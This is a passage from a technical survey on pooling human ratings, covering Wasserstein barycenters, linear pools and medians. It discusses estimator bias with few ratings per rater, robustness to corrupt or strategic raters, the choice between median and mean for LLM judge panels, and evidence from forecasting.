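| | 100 raters, 1 rating each | 50 raters, 2 each | 20 raters, 5 each | 10 raters, 10 each | 5 raters, 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
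| Typical error | 11.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Same ratings each, unlimited raters | 11.5 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

When each rater gives only one rating, increasing the number of raters from 100 to infinity improves the estimate by only 0.2 points. Asking 20 people five times each cuts the error by more than half compared with asking 100 people once, and it costs the same if we ignore recruitment.

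Bigot and colleagues also ask how large $m$ must be for the squared error to keep falling in proportion to $1/n$. If the barycenter is uniform, $m$ has to be at least about $\sqrt n$. For a wider class of distributions, $m \ge n$ is enough, and for a normal distribution $m$ should be slightly larger than $n$. They prove that no estimator can converge faster than $1/n$ across all the cases they consider. These are only the conditions for the bias to stay below the error from sampling raters, so a developer with 1,000 raters doesn't need 1,000 ratings from each to get a useful answer.

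In simulations with 10 to 200 raters giving 10 to 200 ratings each, adding raters clearly reduced the error, while adding ratings made little difference. The simulated raters differed greatly in their average scores, with a Fréchet variance $V$ of about 1.35, compared with a within-rater variance of about 1. Even so, the exact formula gives a bias of about 0.05 at ten ratings each, which is larger than $V/n$ when the number of raters $n$ is above about 27. With close to 200 raters, more ratings from each should therefore reduce the error a good deal. Smoothing each rater's ratings into a continuous curve before averaging helped when raters gave 10 to 50 ratings, but not when they gave more than 100.

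A developer may care only about a fixed panel, such as five experts, rather than a population. For this case, Portales and colleagues show that the error in the average transport cost is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/m}$, where $N$ is the number of points in the pooled distribution and $m$ is the smallest number of ratings from any panel member. The bound covers fixed and free support and any weights. However, the constant is so large that, on a scale from 1 to 5, the bound stays above 16, the largest possible squared distance, until each expert has given about 47,000 ratings.

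### Borrowing strength from similar raters

Some raters may give hundreds of ratings and others only one or two. Zhou and Müller (2023), in *Wasserstein Regression with Empirical Measures and Density Estimation for Sparse Data*, handle such data by predicting distributions from background variables. Their method averages the raters' quantile functions with weights that depend on how each rater's background compares with the one of interest. Some weights can be negative, which can make the average decrease in places, so the method replaces it with the nearest function that never decreases. For a person with average background variables, all weights are equal and the result is the ordinary barycenter.

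In one application, Zhou and Müller estimated the distribution of body mass index among four-year-olds in 17 American cohorts. One cohort had only one measurement for girls, but the method still produced a plausible curve by using the other cohorts and the demographic variables. In simulations, the method was more accurate than smoothing each unit's data separately.

If $\lambda$ is the average number of ratings per rater, the error in W2 is of order $n^{-1/2} + \lambda^{-1/2}$. Some raters can therefore give very few ratings, but the average must keep growing for the error to approach zero. The method also needs background variables that predict how people rate. In PluriHarms, raters' traits explained little of the variance in harm ratings, so the method might gain little from pooling information across similar raters.

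### One or two ratings each

In *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling*, Peng, Stijven and colleagues (2026) study what happens when $m$ stays small while $n$ grows. In the simplest case, every rater's true distribution is the standard normal, $N(0,1)$, so nobody disagrees and the true barycenter is also $N(0,1)$.

With $m=1$, the estimate is a single point, the average rating, which approaches 0 as raters are added.

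With $m=2$, we average the lower ratings and the higher ratings separately. The difference between a rater's two ratings has a normal distribution with variance 2, so its average size is $2/\sqrt\pi$, and each rating lies on average $1/\sqrt\pi$, or 0.564, from the pair's midpoint. The midpoints average 0, so the estimate approaches two points at −0.564 and 0.564, each with probability 1/2. The variance of this limit is $1/\pi$, or 0.318, instead of 1, so adding more raters does not correct the error.

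The same thing happens when raters differ. The expected value of a rater's $j$-th lowest rating is a weighted average of that rater's quantile function, $\int Q_i(t)\,b_j(t)\,dt$, and the weights $b_j$ depend only on $j$ and $m$. Averaging over raters replaces $Q_i$ with the barycenter's own quantile function. The estimate therefore approaches the expected sorted values of $m$ draws from the true barycenter, whatever the individual distributions are. These values are generally too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top. The missing variance is the average variance of the sorted values:

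$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{estimate}) \to \mathrm{Var}(\text{barycenter}) - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \mathrm{Var}\big(Y_{(j)}\big)$$

Coarse rating scales lose more of the true variance. Suppose every rater is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5. With two ratings from each of unlimited raters, the estimate puts probability 1/2 on each of 4.25 and 4.75 instead of 4 and 5. The table gives the share of the true variance that remains with unlimited raters.

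| Ratings per rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is $N(0,1)$ | 0% | 32% | 48% | 64% | 79% | 88% |
| Everyone is torn between 4 and 5 | 0% | 25% | 38% | 51% | 65% | 75% |

For the raters torn between two scores, the lost variance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of ratings each gives, so halving it takes four times as many ratings. With 100 ratings each, 11% of the variance would still be missing. The convergence rates of Bigot and colleagues don't apply here because they assume distributions with densities.

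### The linear pool is unbiased

The share of a rater's ratings at or below a score $x$ is on average that rater's true probability $F_i(x)$, even if there is only one rating. The average of these shares across raters is therefore an unbiased estimate of the linear pool at any $m$. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F_i(x))}{n} + \frac{\mathbb E\big[F_i(x)\,(1-F_i(x))\big]}{nm}$$

If the total number of ratings $nm$ is fixed, this variance is smallest when every rating comes from a different person. Preference datasets have one judgement per person, which is the best design for the linear pool but the worst for the barycenter.

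The contrast also distorts estimates of disagreement, because the Fréchet variance is the linear pool's variance minus the barycenter's. When every rater's distribution is $N(0,1)$ and each rater gives two ratings, the linear pool's estimated variance approaches 1 and the barycenter's approaches 0.318. The estimated Fréchet variance therefore approaches 0.682, although the true value is 0. A developer who reported this number would be mistaking the raters' own uncertainty for disagreement between them.

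All these results assume that the number of ratings a person gives is unrelated to their distribution. If undecided people re-rate answers more often, the raters with the most data will be unusually uncertain. Even the linear pool is then biased if we weight ratings equally instead of raters.

### Two populations with the same data

A better estimator can't fully solve the problem, because a few ratings per person don't contain enough information. Peng and colleagues prove, using binary outcomes, that if the number of ratings per person $m$ is bounded, the barycenter is not identifiable without further assumptions. Two populations can have different barycenters and still produce exactly the same distribution of data.

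Suppose each rater scores an answer twice, giving it either a 1 or a 5 each time. In population A, half the raters give a 5 with probability 1/4, and the other half with probability 3/4. In population B, an eighth of the raters never give a 5, an eighth always do, and the rest give one with probability 1/2.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Two 5s | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| One of each | 3/8 | 3/8 |
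| Two 1s | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Linear pool | half on 1, half on 5 | half on 1, half on 5 |
| True barycenter | 1/4 on 1, 1/2 on 3, 1/4 on 5 | half on 1.5, half on 4.5 |
| Usual estimate | half on 2.25, half on 3.75 | half on 2.25, half on 3.75 |

We can't distinguish these populations from two ratings per person, however many raters there are. Two ratings determine only the mean and variance of the raters' probabilities of giving a 5, which are 1/2 and 1/16 in both populations. In general, $m$ ratings per person determine only the first $m$ moments of these probabilities (the averages of the probability, its square and so on up to its $m$-th power), but the barycenter depends on their whole distribution.

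Two ratings per person are still enough to estimate how much of the spread lies within raters and how much lies between them. The variance between a person's two ratings is an unbiased estimate of within-rater variance, which averages 3 in both populations. The remaining variance of 1 is the variance of the raters' means. A developer who needs only this split can therefore skip the barycenter.

A strong enough assumption also makes the barycenter identifiable. If each rater's ratings are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the raters' means are also normally distributed, then only some of the raters need to give two ratings each. Standard software for mixed models can then estimate the barycenter. But the estimate depends on the assumption, and scores from 1 to 5 can't be normally distributed.

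### A corrected estimator

Peng and colleagues propose an estimator with weaker assumptions. It uses the fact that a rater's quantile at level $\alpha$ is at or below $x$ exactly when the rater's probability of a score at or below $x$ is at least $\alpha$. Probabilities are easier to learn from a few ratings than quantiles are, because a count of ratings at or below $x$ follows a binomial distribution. On a scale from 1 to 5, the steps are:

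1. Pick a cut-off $x$, such as 3, and count how many of each rater's ratings are at or below it.
2. Use these counts to estimate how the true probabilities $F_i(3)$ vary across raters. Statisticians call this a binomial mixture problem. One option is to assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the range from 0 to 1.
3. Read off the estimated share of raters with $F_i(3) \ge \alpha$. This is the share whose quantile at level $\alpha$ is 3 or lower.
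4. Repeat for the cut-offs 1, 2 and 4. If the four shares ever decrease as the cut-off rises, adjust them so that they don't.
5. Average the raters' quantiles. On this scale, the average is 5 minus the sum of the four shares.
6. Repeat for other values of $\alpha$ to get the whole barycenter.

For the median, $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the estimated shares are 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the barycenter's median is 5 − 1.65 = 3.35. Treating the observed proportions in step 2 as the true probabilities gives the usual, biased estimate.

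In populations A and B, the beta distribution that fits the counts has both parameters equal to 1.5. The corrected barycenter has a variance of 1.69, compared with 0.56 for the usual estimate and true variances of 2 and 2.25. The correction recovers most of the missing spread even though the beta assumption is false in both populations, but it gives both the same variance, which is too low.

Peng and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate converges to the true barycenter if the scale is bounded, the family chosen in step 2 is right, the data can identify that family's parameters, and the shares in step 4 form a valid set. Under further conditions, the estimate's errors are approximately normal, which gives confidence intervals.

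They tested the estimator in two simulations, each with 500 runs. Each unit (a rater, in our terms) supplied 3 to 10 observations. Setting A used a scale from 0 to 10, and the beta assumption was correct. In setting B, each distribution was a mixture of two bell curves, so the assumption was false. The table gives typical errors with 500 units. The unrestricted fit in the last row lets the probabilities in step 2 follow any distribution.

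| Estimator | A, all levels | A, top levels | B, all levels | B, bottom levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | 0.250 | 1.254 | 0.605 | 3.223 |
| Corrected, beta | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.237 | 0.211 |
| Corrected, flexible curve | 0.066 | 0.184 | 0.164 | 0.692 |
| Corrected, unrestricted fit | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.264 |

The gains are largest in the top and bottom 5% of quantile levels (the tails), which matter most to a developer who wants to know the chance of severe harm. In setting A, 95% confidence intervals from the beta version contained the truth between 90% and 98% of the time, depending on the quantile level, compared with 0% to 97% for the usual estimate. In setting B, intervals from the beta and flexible versions were unreliable and generally got worse as units were added, because the estimates converged on a wrong answer. The unrestricted fit had reliable intervals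 in both settings, but in setting A it was less accurate than the usual estimate outside the tails, and its theory is incomplete.

Peng and colleagues also applied the method to HIV genetic sequences from two vaccine trials, with about 6.5 sequences per participant. The corrected and usual estimates were nearly identical for a feature that hardly varied within a participant, but differed noticeably in the tails for one that varied more. By analogy, raters who give the same answer the same score every time need no correction.

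### Does it suit five-point scales?

A short scale makes the computation easy, since there are only four binomial mixture problems to solve. It also guarantees one of the hardest technical conditions for the confidence intervals, because small errors can't accumulate over many cut-offs.

The beta assumption is harder to defend. A rater who would never score an answer below 3 has exactly 0 probability of giving a 2 or lower, and many raters may be like this. A beta distribution can put a lot of weight near 0, but none on exactly 0. A developer could let the model assign positive probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1, but a few ratings per person may not be enough to identify the extra parameters. Neither simulation used a scale with a few fixed scores, so the size of the error from the beta assumption on such a scale is unknown.

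Repeated ratings also have to be independent. Someone who remembers giving an answer a 4 may give it another 4 for consistency, which makes people look more certain than they are. If each person rates an answer only once, the method can't estimate the width of the beta distribution, because the counts determine only the average probability. It therefore can't help with existing preference datasets, but it could be useful in a new study that asks each person about the same answer three to ten times.

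### Raban's balanced choices

Raban's estimator for incomplete tables has the same bias, because it estimates each rater's scale from the items that rater happened to score. The balanced-choices assumption rules out this bias by requiring each rater's observed quantiles to be right on average.

Suppose there are five items that everyone would score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a developer assigns each rater two of them at random. The lower of a rater's two scores averages 2 and the higher averages 4. Balanced choices would require the observed quantile to average 1 at the level 0.1 and 2 at the level 0.3. But a rater's lower score is the observed quantile at both levels, so the two averages must be equal, and no way of choosing two items per rater could satisfy the assumption.

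The estimated consensus scale then has half its probability on 2 and half on 4, with a variance of 1 instead of 2. The estimator's second step matches the items' final scores to this scale, so the scores will be too close together. The order of the items may be less affected. The bias is probably small for most of the MyAnimeList data, where users gave about 150 ratings each on average, but some users gave only ten. The bias could be substantial for a developer whose raters each score five or ten answers.

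### Noise passes into the barycenter

So far, every rating has been a true draw from the rater's distribution. Real ratings also contain slips, such as misclicks and moments of inattention. Suppose each slip adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $e$ to the rating. In the normal model of a large panel, with within-rater spread $s$, between-rater spread $t$ and overall mean $\mu$, even unlimited ratings give

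$$\text{barycenter} = N(\mu,\, s^2+e^2) \qquad\quad \text{linear pool} = N(\mu,\, s^2+t^2+e^2)$$

Adding raters or ratings does not remove the noise, because the noise is part of each rater's observed distribution. If every rater is certain ($s=0$) but their slips have a standard deviation of 10 points, the barycenter also has a standard deviation of 10 points.

The barycenter filters out stable errors that average zero across raters, but not errors that vary from one occasion to the next. For example, if one rater always scores five points too low and another always scores five points too high, their errors cancel in the barycenter and show up in the Fréchet variance instead.

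Too few ratings make the barycenter too narrow, while noise makes it too wide, so the two errors can cancel out. With $s = 10$, $e = 14.5$ and two ratings each, the estimate's standard deviation approaches 9.9, close to the true value of 10. The corrected estimator would remove only the first error and return about 17.6. Repeated ratings alone can't separate $s$ from $e$, since both make a person's ratings vary. A developer would need other evidence, such as how much people's ratings vary on questions they have no doubt about.

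### How many people per item?

Annotation studies vary the number of raters and usually take one label from each, so their results concern the linear pool. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained the language model DeBERTa on soft labels from random subsets of these raters, then tested it on new items against the labels of all 100.

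One measure was the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's. The other was the correlation between the two distributions' entropies (a standard measure of uncertainty), which shows whether the model was most uncertain about the items that people disagreed about most. Kohli repeated the experiment on the safety ratings in DICES. The table shows the improvement over majority labels with each number of people, as a percentage of the improvement with everyone available (100 people in ChaosNLI, 58 in DICES).

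| People per item | ChaosNLI, divergence | ChaosNLI, contested items | DICES, divergence | DICES, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About ten people per item were enough to match the distributions fairly well, but recognising contested items took 20 to 50 people. Kohli explains that the divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular label, which a few people can estimate well, whereas the entropy also depends on the rarer labels.

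These numbers are for training a model on about 2,000 items, where errors in the labels partly average out. They are too optimistic for estimating the distribution of a single item. The entropy of an item's labels from ten people correlated at only 0.74 with the entropy from all 100. Kohli also used all 100 people's labels to decide when to stop training, which a developer on a budget couldn't do.

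*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) points out that the parts of ChaosNLI in question contain only items on which exactly three of the five original annotators agreed. Easier items might need fewer people. Kohli expects the difference between the two measures to carry over to other tasks, but not the exact numbers.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds a similar figure for polarization, measured from the histogram of ratings. Its estimates became more reliable as annotators were added, but improved little beyond about 20 per item. Some variability remained even with very large numbers of annotators, which the study tentatively attributes to noise in the data.

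By these standards, the three to five raters per item in HelpSteer2 may be enough to train a model on the distribution of scores, but too few to identify divisive answers reliably. For a barycenter of people's own uncertainty, even 100 raters would not be enough if each gave one score. A developer who wants that kind of barycenter should ask perhaps 20 people to rate each answer several times, or ask them once for the probability they would assign to each score.

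## How do unreliable or strategic raters affect it?

A careless or dishonest rater moves a Wasserstein barycenter in proportion to how far the false rating is from the true one, as with an ordinary mean. That rater has no effect on a Wasserstein median if the others agree, but can determine it if the others are evenly split.

### How often do people contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical prompts and answers scored by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median rater's rate was 56%, so the people who supplied many pairs must have been far more consistent than the typical rater. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

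PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it compares each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts judged to have the same meaning. In 71% of the 281 comparisons, the two harm ratings were within 15 points of each other. They were 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5% and more than 30 apart in 16.7%. One person rated two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Some of the smaller gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts.

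Removing the least consistent PluriHarms raters changed verdicts on harm because these raters had given lower harm ratings than the others. Random answering could explain part of this gap. Someone who picks numbers uniformly from 0 to 100 averages 50, which lowers the mean for any prompt that attentive raters rate above 50 on average.

A rater who scores at random affects each pooling rule differently. Suppose nine raters are certain of a 4 and the tenth is equally likely to give any score from 1 to 5. The linear pool puts 92% on 4 and 2% on each other score. The barycenter puts 20% on each of 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4 and 4.1. Both have a mean of 3.9, but the linear pool's variance is 0.29 and the barycenter's is 0.02. The Wasserstein median still puts 100% on 4.

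Developers can also try to identify unreliable raters before pooling. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checking annotators' choices against an expert's with showing them some pairs twice. The repeat check has the lower theoretical error bound if the probability that annotators agree with themselves is at least the average of

$$4\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big|\,\big|p_e-\tfrac12\big|$$

where $p$ and $p_e$ are the annotators' and the expert's probabilities of preferring the first answer. If both are 0.6 for every pair, the threshold is only 0.04, because even diligent people often disagree with an expert about close calls. If both are 0.95, it rises to 0.81. But a repeat check can't catch someone who misreports the same way twice.

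### How far can one rater move the result?

If a rater with weight $w$ moves their whole distribution up by $d$ points, the barycenter moves up by $wd$. On an unlimited scale, a single rater can therefore move it as far as they like. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, prove that the same holds for the common regularised versions, including debiased Sinkhorn barycenters. With squared distance, all these versions have a mean equal to the weighted average of the raters' means, so one rater with an extreme mean can move the result arbitrarily far.

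Suppose ten raters are certain that an answer has a harm score of 0, and some of them then switch to 100:

| Raters who switch | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barycenter | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Linear pool's probability of 100 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Wasserstein median | 0 | 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 100 | 100 |

Carlier and colleagues prove that corrupt raters can't move the median arbitrarily far unless they hold at least half of the weight. On a single scale, if honest raters hold more than half of the weight, the median at every quantile level also lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The compromise in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* also tolerates corruption of just under half the raters.

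Bonnet-Weill and colleagues show that essentially no rule can do better if its result shifts whenever all the ratings shift together. If half the raters shift their scores by 1,000 points, the data can't be used to tell which half to believe.

These guarantees cover corrupt raters but not corrupt ratings spread across all raters. *Wasserstein Spatial Depth* (2024) points out that when we estimate each distribution from $m$ observations, changing one observation in each can move all the distributions arbitrarily far. For example, a software fault that turns one of every rater's five ratings into a 5 would raise the top fifth of everyone's distribution, which would raise the median too.

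On a scale from 1 to 5, no rater can move the result by more than four points. The table shows how far one rater among ten can move the pooled mean by switching between 1 and 5:

| Rule | Nine others certain of 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Barycenter | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Logarithmic pool | undefined after the switch | 4 |
| Wasserstein median, lower value in a tie | 0 | 4 |

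A single rater can move the median most when the panel is divided. If four of the other nine raters are certain of 1 and five are certain of 5, the tenth can either create a tie, which this rule settles at 1, or give the 5s a majority. Taking the midpoint in a tie reduces the largest shift from 4 to 2. The logarithmic pool's worst case arises because any rater can veto a score by giving it zero probability. If the other nine give every score some probability, the tenth can make the pool certain of 1 or certain of 5.

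One rater can shift the mean by the same maximum amount under the linear pool and the barycenter, but can change the probability of an event more under the barycenter. With ten raters, one can change that probability by at most ten percentage points under the linear pool, but from 100% to 0% under the barycenter. If all ten are certain of a 4 and one switches to a 3, the barycenter moves from 4 to 3.9, so the probability of a score of at least 4 falls to zero. Rounding to whole scores in a way that preserves the mean would limit the drop to ten percentage points in this case.

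### Trimming the raters who disagree most

Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *Wide Consensus Aggregation in the Wasserstein Space. Application to Location-Scatter Families*, propose a trimmed barycenter. The developer chooses a share $\alpha$ of the total weight to discard, and the method chooses the pooled distribution $q$ and the reduced weights $v_i$ together:

$$\min_{q,\,v}\ \sum_i v_i\,W_2^2(p_i,q) \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le v_i \le w_i, \quad \sum_i v_i = 1-\alpha$$

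A trimmed barycenter reduces or removes the weight of raters far from the consensus. If corrupt raters hold at most $\alpha$ of the weight, and $\alpha$ is below one half, they can't move the result arbitrarily far, because discarding them would then give a lower objective value than keeping them. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues also prove that a trimmed barycenter exists and that the sample version converges to the population version.

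However, trimming can increase one rater's influence on a divided panel. Suppose that on a panel of ten, five raters are certain of 1, four are certain of 5, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the tenth says 1, the method drops one of the 5s and returns 2.33. If the tenth says 5, the panel is evenly split, and dropping a 1 gives 3.22. The tenth rater can therefore shift the result by 0.89, more than twice the limit for the ordinary barycenter.

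More seriously, trimming can discard a real minority view. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give the example of a network of hospitals, where one hospital's results may look odd because its data are contaminated or because its patients really are different. The method treats both cases alike. Suppose eight raters are certain that a message has a harm score of 10, and two are certain that the score is 90. The barycenter is 26, but the Wasserstein median and a trimmed barycenter with $\alpha = 0.2$ both put all their probability on 10, whether the two raters are saboteurs or the only people who recognised a coded threat. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, so the raters removed by trimming may sometimes be the best informed.

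One alternative is to keep several barycenters. *Robust clustering tools based on optimal transportation* (2016) divides the distributions into $k$ groups, finds a barycenter for each, and trims only the distributions that fit no group. With two groups and no trimming, the result would keep both the 10 and the 90. Coordinated saboteurs would also get their own group, so someone still has to examine the groups.

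Bonnet-Weill and colleagues instead limit every rater's influence by pulling the median towards a fixed anchor. For single scores $x_i$ and an anchor $a$, the pooled score $y$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{L}(y-a)^2 + \sum_i w_i\,|y-x_i|$$

A rater with weight $w_i$ can move the pooled score $y$ by at most $L w_i$, even on an evenly split panel. With $L = 2$ and an anchor of 3, one of ten equally weighted raters can move it by at most 0.2. The drawback is that if all ten raters are certain of a 5, the pooled score is only 4. Tournesol, a content recommendation platform, uses rules with this kind of limit.

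### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose nine raters are certain of a 2, while the tenth thinks the answer deserves a 3 and wants the pooled score to be as close to 3 as possible. An honest 3 makes the barycenter 2.1, but a 5 makes it 2.3. On an unlimited scale, the rater would report 12, which makes the barycenter exactly 3. The Wasserstein median is 2 whatever this rater reports, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

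The linear pool has the same problem with probabilities. If nine raters give serious harm a 10% chance and the tenth gives it 30%, the pooled chance is 12%. By claiming 100%, the tenth rater can raise it to 19%, which is closer to their real view.

Exaggeration on both sides can distort the apparent disagreement more than the mean. Suppose six raters think an answer deserves a 2 and four think it deserves a 4. If everyone is honest, the mean is 2.8 and the Fréchet variance is 0.96. If everyone tries to pull the mean towards their own view, the first group reports 1 and the second reports 5. The mean falls only to 2.6, but the Fréchet variance quadruples to 3.84, so moderate disagreement would look extreme to a developer.

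Paid raters who never see the pooled result have little reason to misreport their judgements to influence it, but people who rate content on a public platform or have a stake in a model's outputs have more.

### Medians of cumulative probabilities

Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, study rules that remove this incentive for probability distributions on an ordered scale. Under their condition, level-strategyproofness, a rater who thinks the pooled probability of "a score of 3 or less" is too low cannot raise it by misreporting, and a rater who thinks it is too high cannot lower it. The same holds for every other threshold on the scale.

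Taking the median of the raters' cumulative probabilities at each threshold meets this condition. Suppose three raters put the probability of a score of 3 or less at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the median is 0.5. The third rater wants the median to be higher, but reporting 1 instead of 0.9 leaves it unchanged, and reporting less than 0.5 lowers it. With an odd number of equally weighted raters, this rule is the Wasserstein median.

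Laraki and Varloot prove that every level-strategyproof rule that treats raters alike is a median of this kind, possibly with some fixed extra values included at each threshold. One choice of extra values protects minorities. The proportional-cumulative rule computes

$$F(x) = \operatorname{median}\Big(F_1(x),\dots,F_n(x),\ \tfrac1n,\tfrac2n,\dots,\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)$$

where $F_i(x)$ is rater $i$'s probability of a score of $x$ or less. Suppose two raters are certain of 1 and a third is certain of 5. The plain median is certain of 1. Under the proportional rule, the values at each threshold from 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, with a median of 2/3. The pooled distribution therefore puts 2/3 on 1 and 1/3 on 5, exactly like the linear pool. Laraki and Varloot prove that this is the only level-strategyproof rule that matches the linear pool whenever every rater is certain. When raters are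 uncertain, it can give no probability to a range of scores that they all consider possible.

The incentive result assumes that each rater has a preferred cumulative curve and wants the pooled curve to be as close to it as possible, as measured by W1 or any of a large family of similar distances. If raters instead compare probabilities one outcome at a time and there are at least four outcomes, dictatorship is the only rule that respects unanimous certainty and is strategyproof in both senses. If preferences are unrestricted, dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule.

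These assumptions don't cover a rater who cares about the mean score. In the example with nine 2s and a 3, the proportional rule returns the histogram of reported scores, so the rater who gave the 3 can still raise the mean from 2.1 to 2.3 by reporting a 5. This matters for reward models that learn the mean score. The rules also elicit the result each rater wants, which may differ from what the rater believes on questions of fact.

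These results also require a single scale. For several attributes, Bonnet-Weill and colleagues cite a proof that the geometric median, the point with the least total straight-line distance to the raters' points, is not strategyproof in general. Taking the median of each attribute separately is strategyproof if raters care about each attribute separately.

### Median or mean for three judges?

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules in practice. It tests how well language models conduct legal consultations, and its judges are also language models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It uses the median of the three judges' scores. When the model under test comes from the same company as one of the judges, the benchmark excludes that judge and averages the other two scores.

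Zhang and colleagues calculated how much 168,383 scores from full panels would change if they used the mean instead of the median. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was between 0.035 and 0.066, depending on the measure. For the two measures that required the most professional judgement, about half of the scores would have changed by more than 0.05. The largest possible change is 1/3, which occurs when two judges give a 1 and the third gives a 0, making the median 1 and the mean 0.67.

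The comparison shows that the choice of rule often matters with three judges, but it doesn't show that the median is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also compared the panel with legal experts on 422 yes–no items, and it matched the experts' majority on 95.5% of them. But with three yes–no votes, the median always agrees with a mean rounded to the nearer verdict, so this check can't show which rule is more accurate. The median protects against only one faulty judge. If two models share a mistake, the median reproduces it in full, while the mean still gives the third judge a third of the weight.

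## Which pooling rule has worked better in tests?

Most of the evidence on which pooling rule is more accurate comes from forecasts, because they can be checked against what happened. Averaging the quantiles of several forecasts produces their Wasserstein barycenter, though forecasters usually don't call it that. Quantile averaging has been more accurate than the linear pool in some tests and less accurate in others, and the result seems to depend largely on whether the individual forecasts were overconfident.

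### Calibration and sharpness

Forecast distributions are calibrated if outcomes fall below their 10% quantiles one time in ten, and likewise at every other level. A forecast is sharp if it concentrates its probability in a narrow range. Forecasters want calibration first, and then as much sharpness as they can get. A distribution is underconfident if it is too wide and overconfident if it is too narrow.

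A common measure of both qualities is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast with cumulative probabilities $F$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf 1[y \le z]\big)^2\, dz$$

Lower scores are better. If the forecaster is certain of a single value, the score is the distance between that value and the outcome.

Suppose one forecaster is certain of a 1 and another is certain of a 5. The linear pool's cumulative probability is 1/2 everywhere between them, so it scores 4 × 1/4 = 1 for any outcome from 1 to 5. The quantile average puts all its probability on 3, so its score is the outcome's distance from 3. Lower scores are better, so the quantile average does better than the linear pool if the outcome is between 2 and 4, and worse if it is below 2 or above 4.

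The two forecasters' own scores average 2 whatever the outcome. Krüger proves that the linear pool always improves on the average forecaster by an amount that depends only on how much the forecasters disagree. Here the improvement is 1. Taylor and Meng prove that quantile averaging never has a worse CRPS than the average forecaster, but its gain depends on the outcome and here ranges from 0 to 2.

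### When is a narrower distribution better?

Krüger calls forecasters realistic if their forecasts score as well, on average, as the forecasts imply. Let $D$ be the average disagreement among realistic forecasters. Linear pooling widens the distribution, so the pool's implied score is worse than the average forecaster's by $D$. But its actual score is better by $D$ because some of the forecasters' errors cancel, so the pool is underconfident by $2D$. This holds for the CRPS, squared error and many related scores.

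One of Krüger's examples has an outcome that is the sum of three independent components and some noise. Each of three forecasters sees one component, and reports the correct distribution given what they know. With squared error as the measure, the averages are:

| | Variance of the forecast | Squared error of its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.17 | 2.83 |
| Quantile average | 3.5 | 2.83 |

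Both pooled forecasts are too wide, but the quantile average is closer to the right width. Krüger proves that, under mild conditions, the quantile average of realistic forecasts is underconfident as measured by the CRPS, though it is no more uncertain than the linear pool. Both also fail a stricter test of calibration.

The extra sharpness helped only slightly in Krüger's simulation of this example. The linear pool had a CRPS of 0.96 and the quantile average 0.95, while someone who saw all three components would have scored 0.68. When one forecaster was about 30% more accurate than the others, the equally weighted pools scored 1.09 and 1.08, and the best forecaster alone scored 1.01. Giving that forecaster more weight would have helped more than changing the pooling rule.

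The linear pool's extra width can be an advantage if the individual forecasts are overconfident. Suppose the raters in the model of a large panel are forecasting a future event. The barycenter has a standard deviation of 10 and the linear pool has one of about 18, but both have the same mean, so they miss by the same amount. The barycenter has the better width if the typical miss is 10 points or less, and the linear pool does if it is 18 points or more. For a typical miss between those values, the ideal width is also between them.

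### Results from forecasting

Taylor and Meng review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) found that averaging quantiles worked better than averaging probabilities in surveys of professional economic forecasters. Busetti (2017) found the same for economic growth and inflation, using weights based on past performance. Averaging probabilities worked better in two studies of electricity prices, while averaging quantiles worked better in a third. A study of wave heights found little difference.

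The tests closest to human ratings pooled probability distributions that experts gave from their own judgement. Cooke and others analysed many such studies across various fields and found the linear pool noticeably more accurate than quantile averaging, which they warned can make distributions too narrow. The experts were estimating quantities with true values, so the result may apply to raters who judge facts, but it is little evidence about raters who judge matters of taste.

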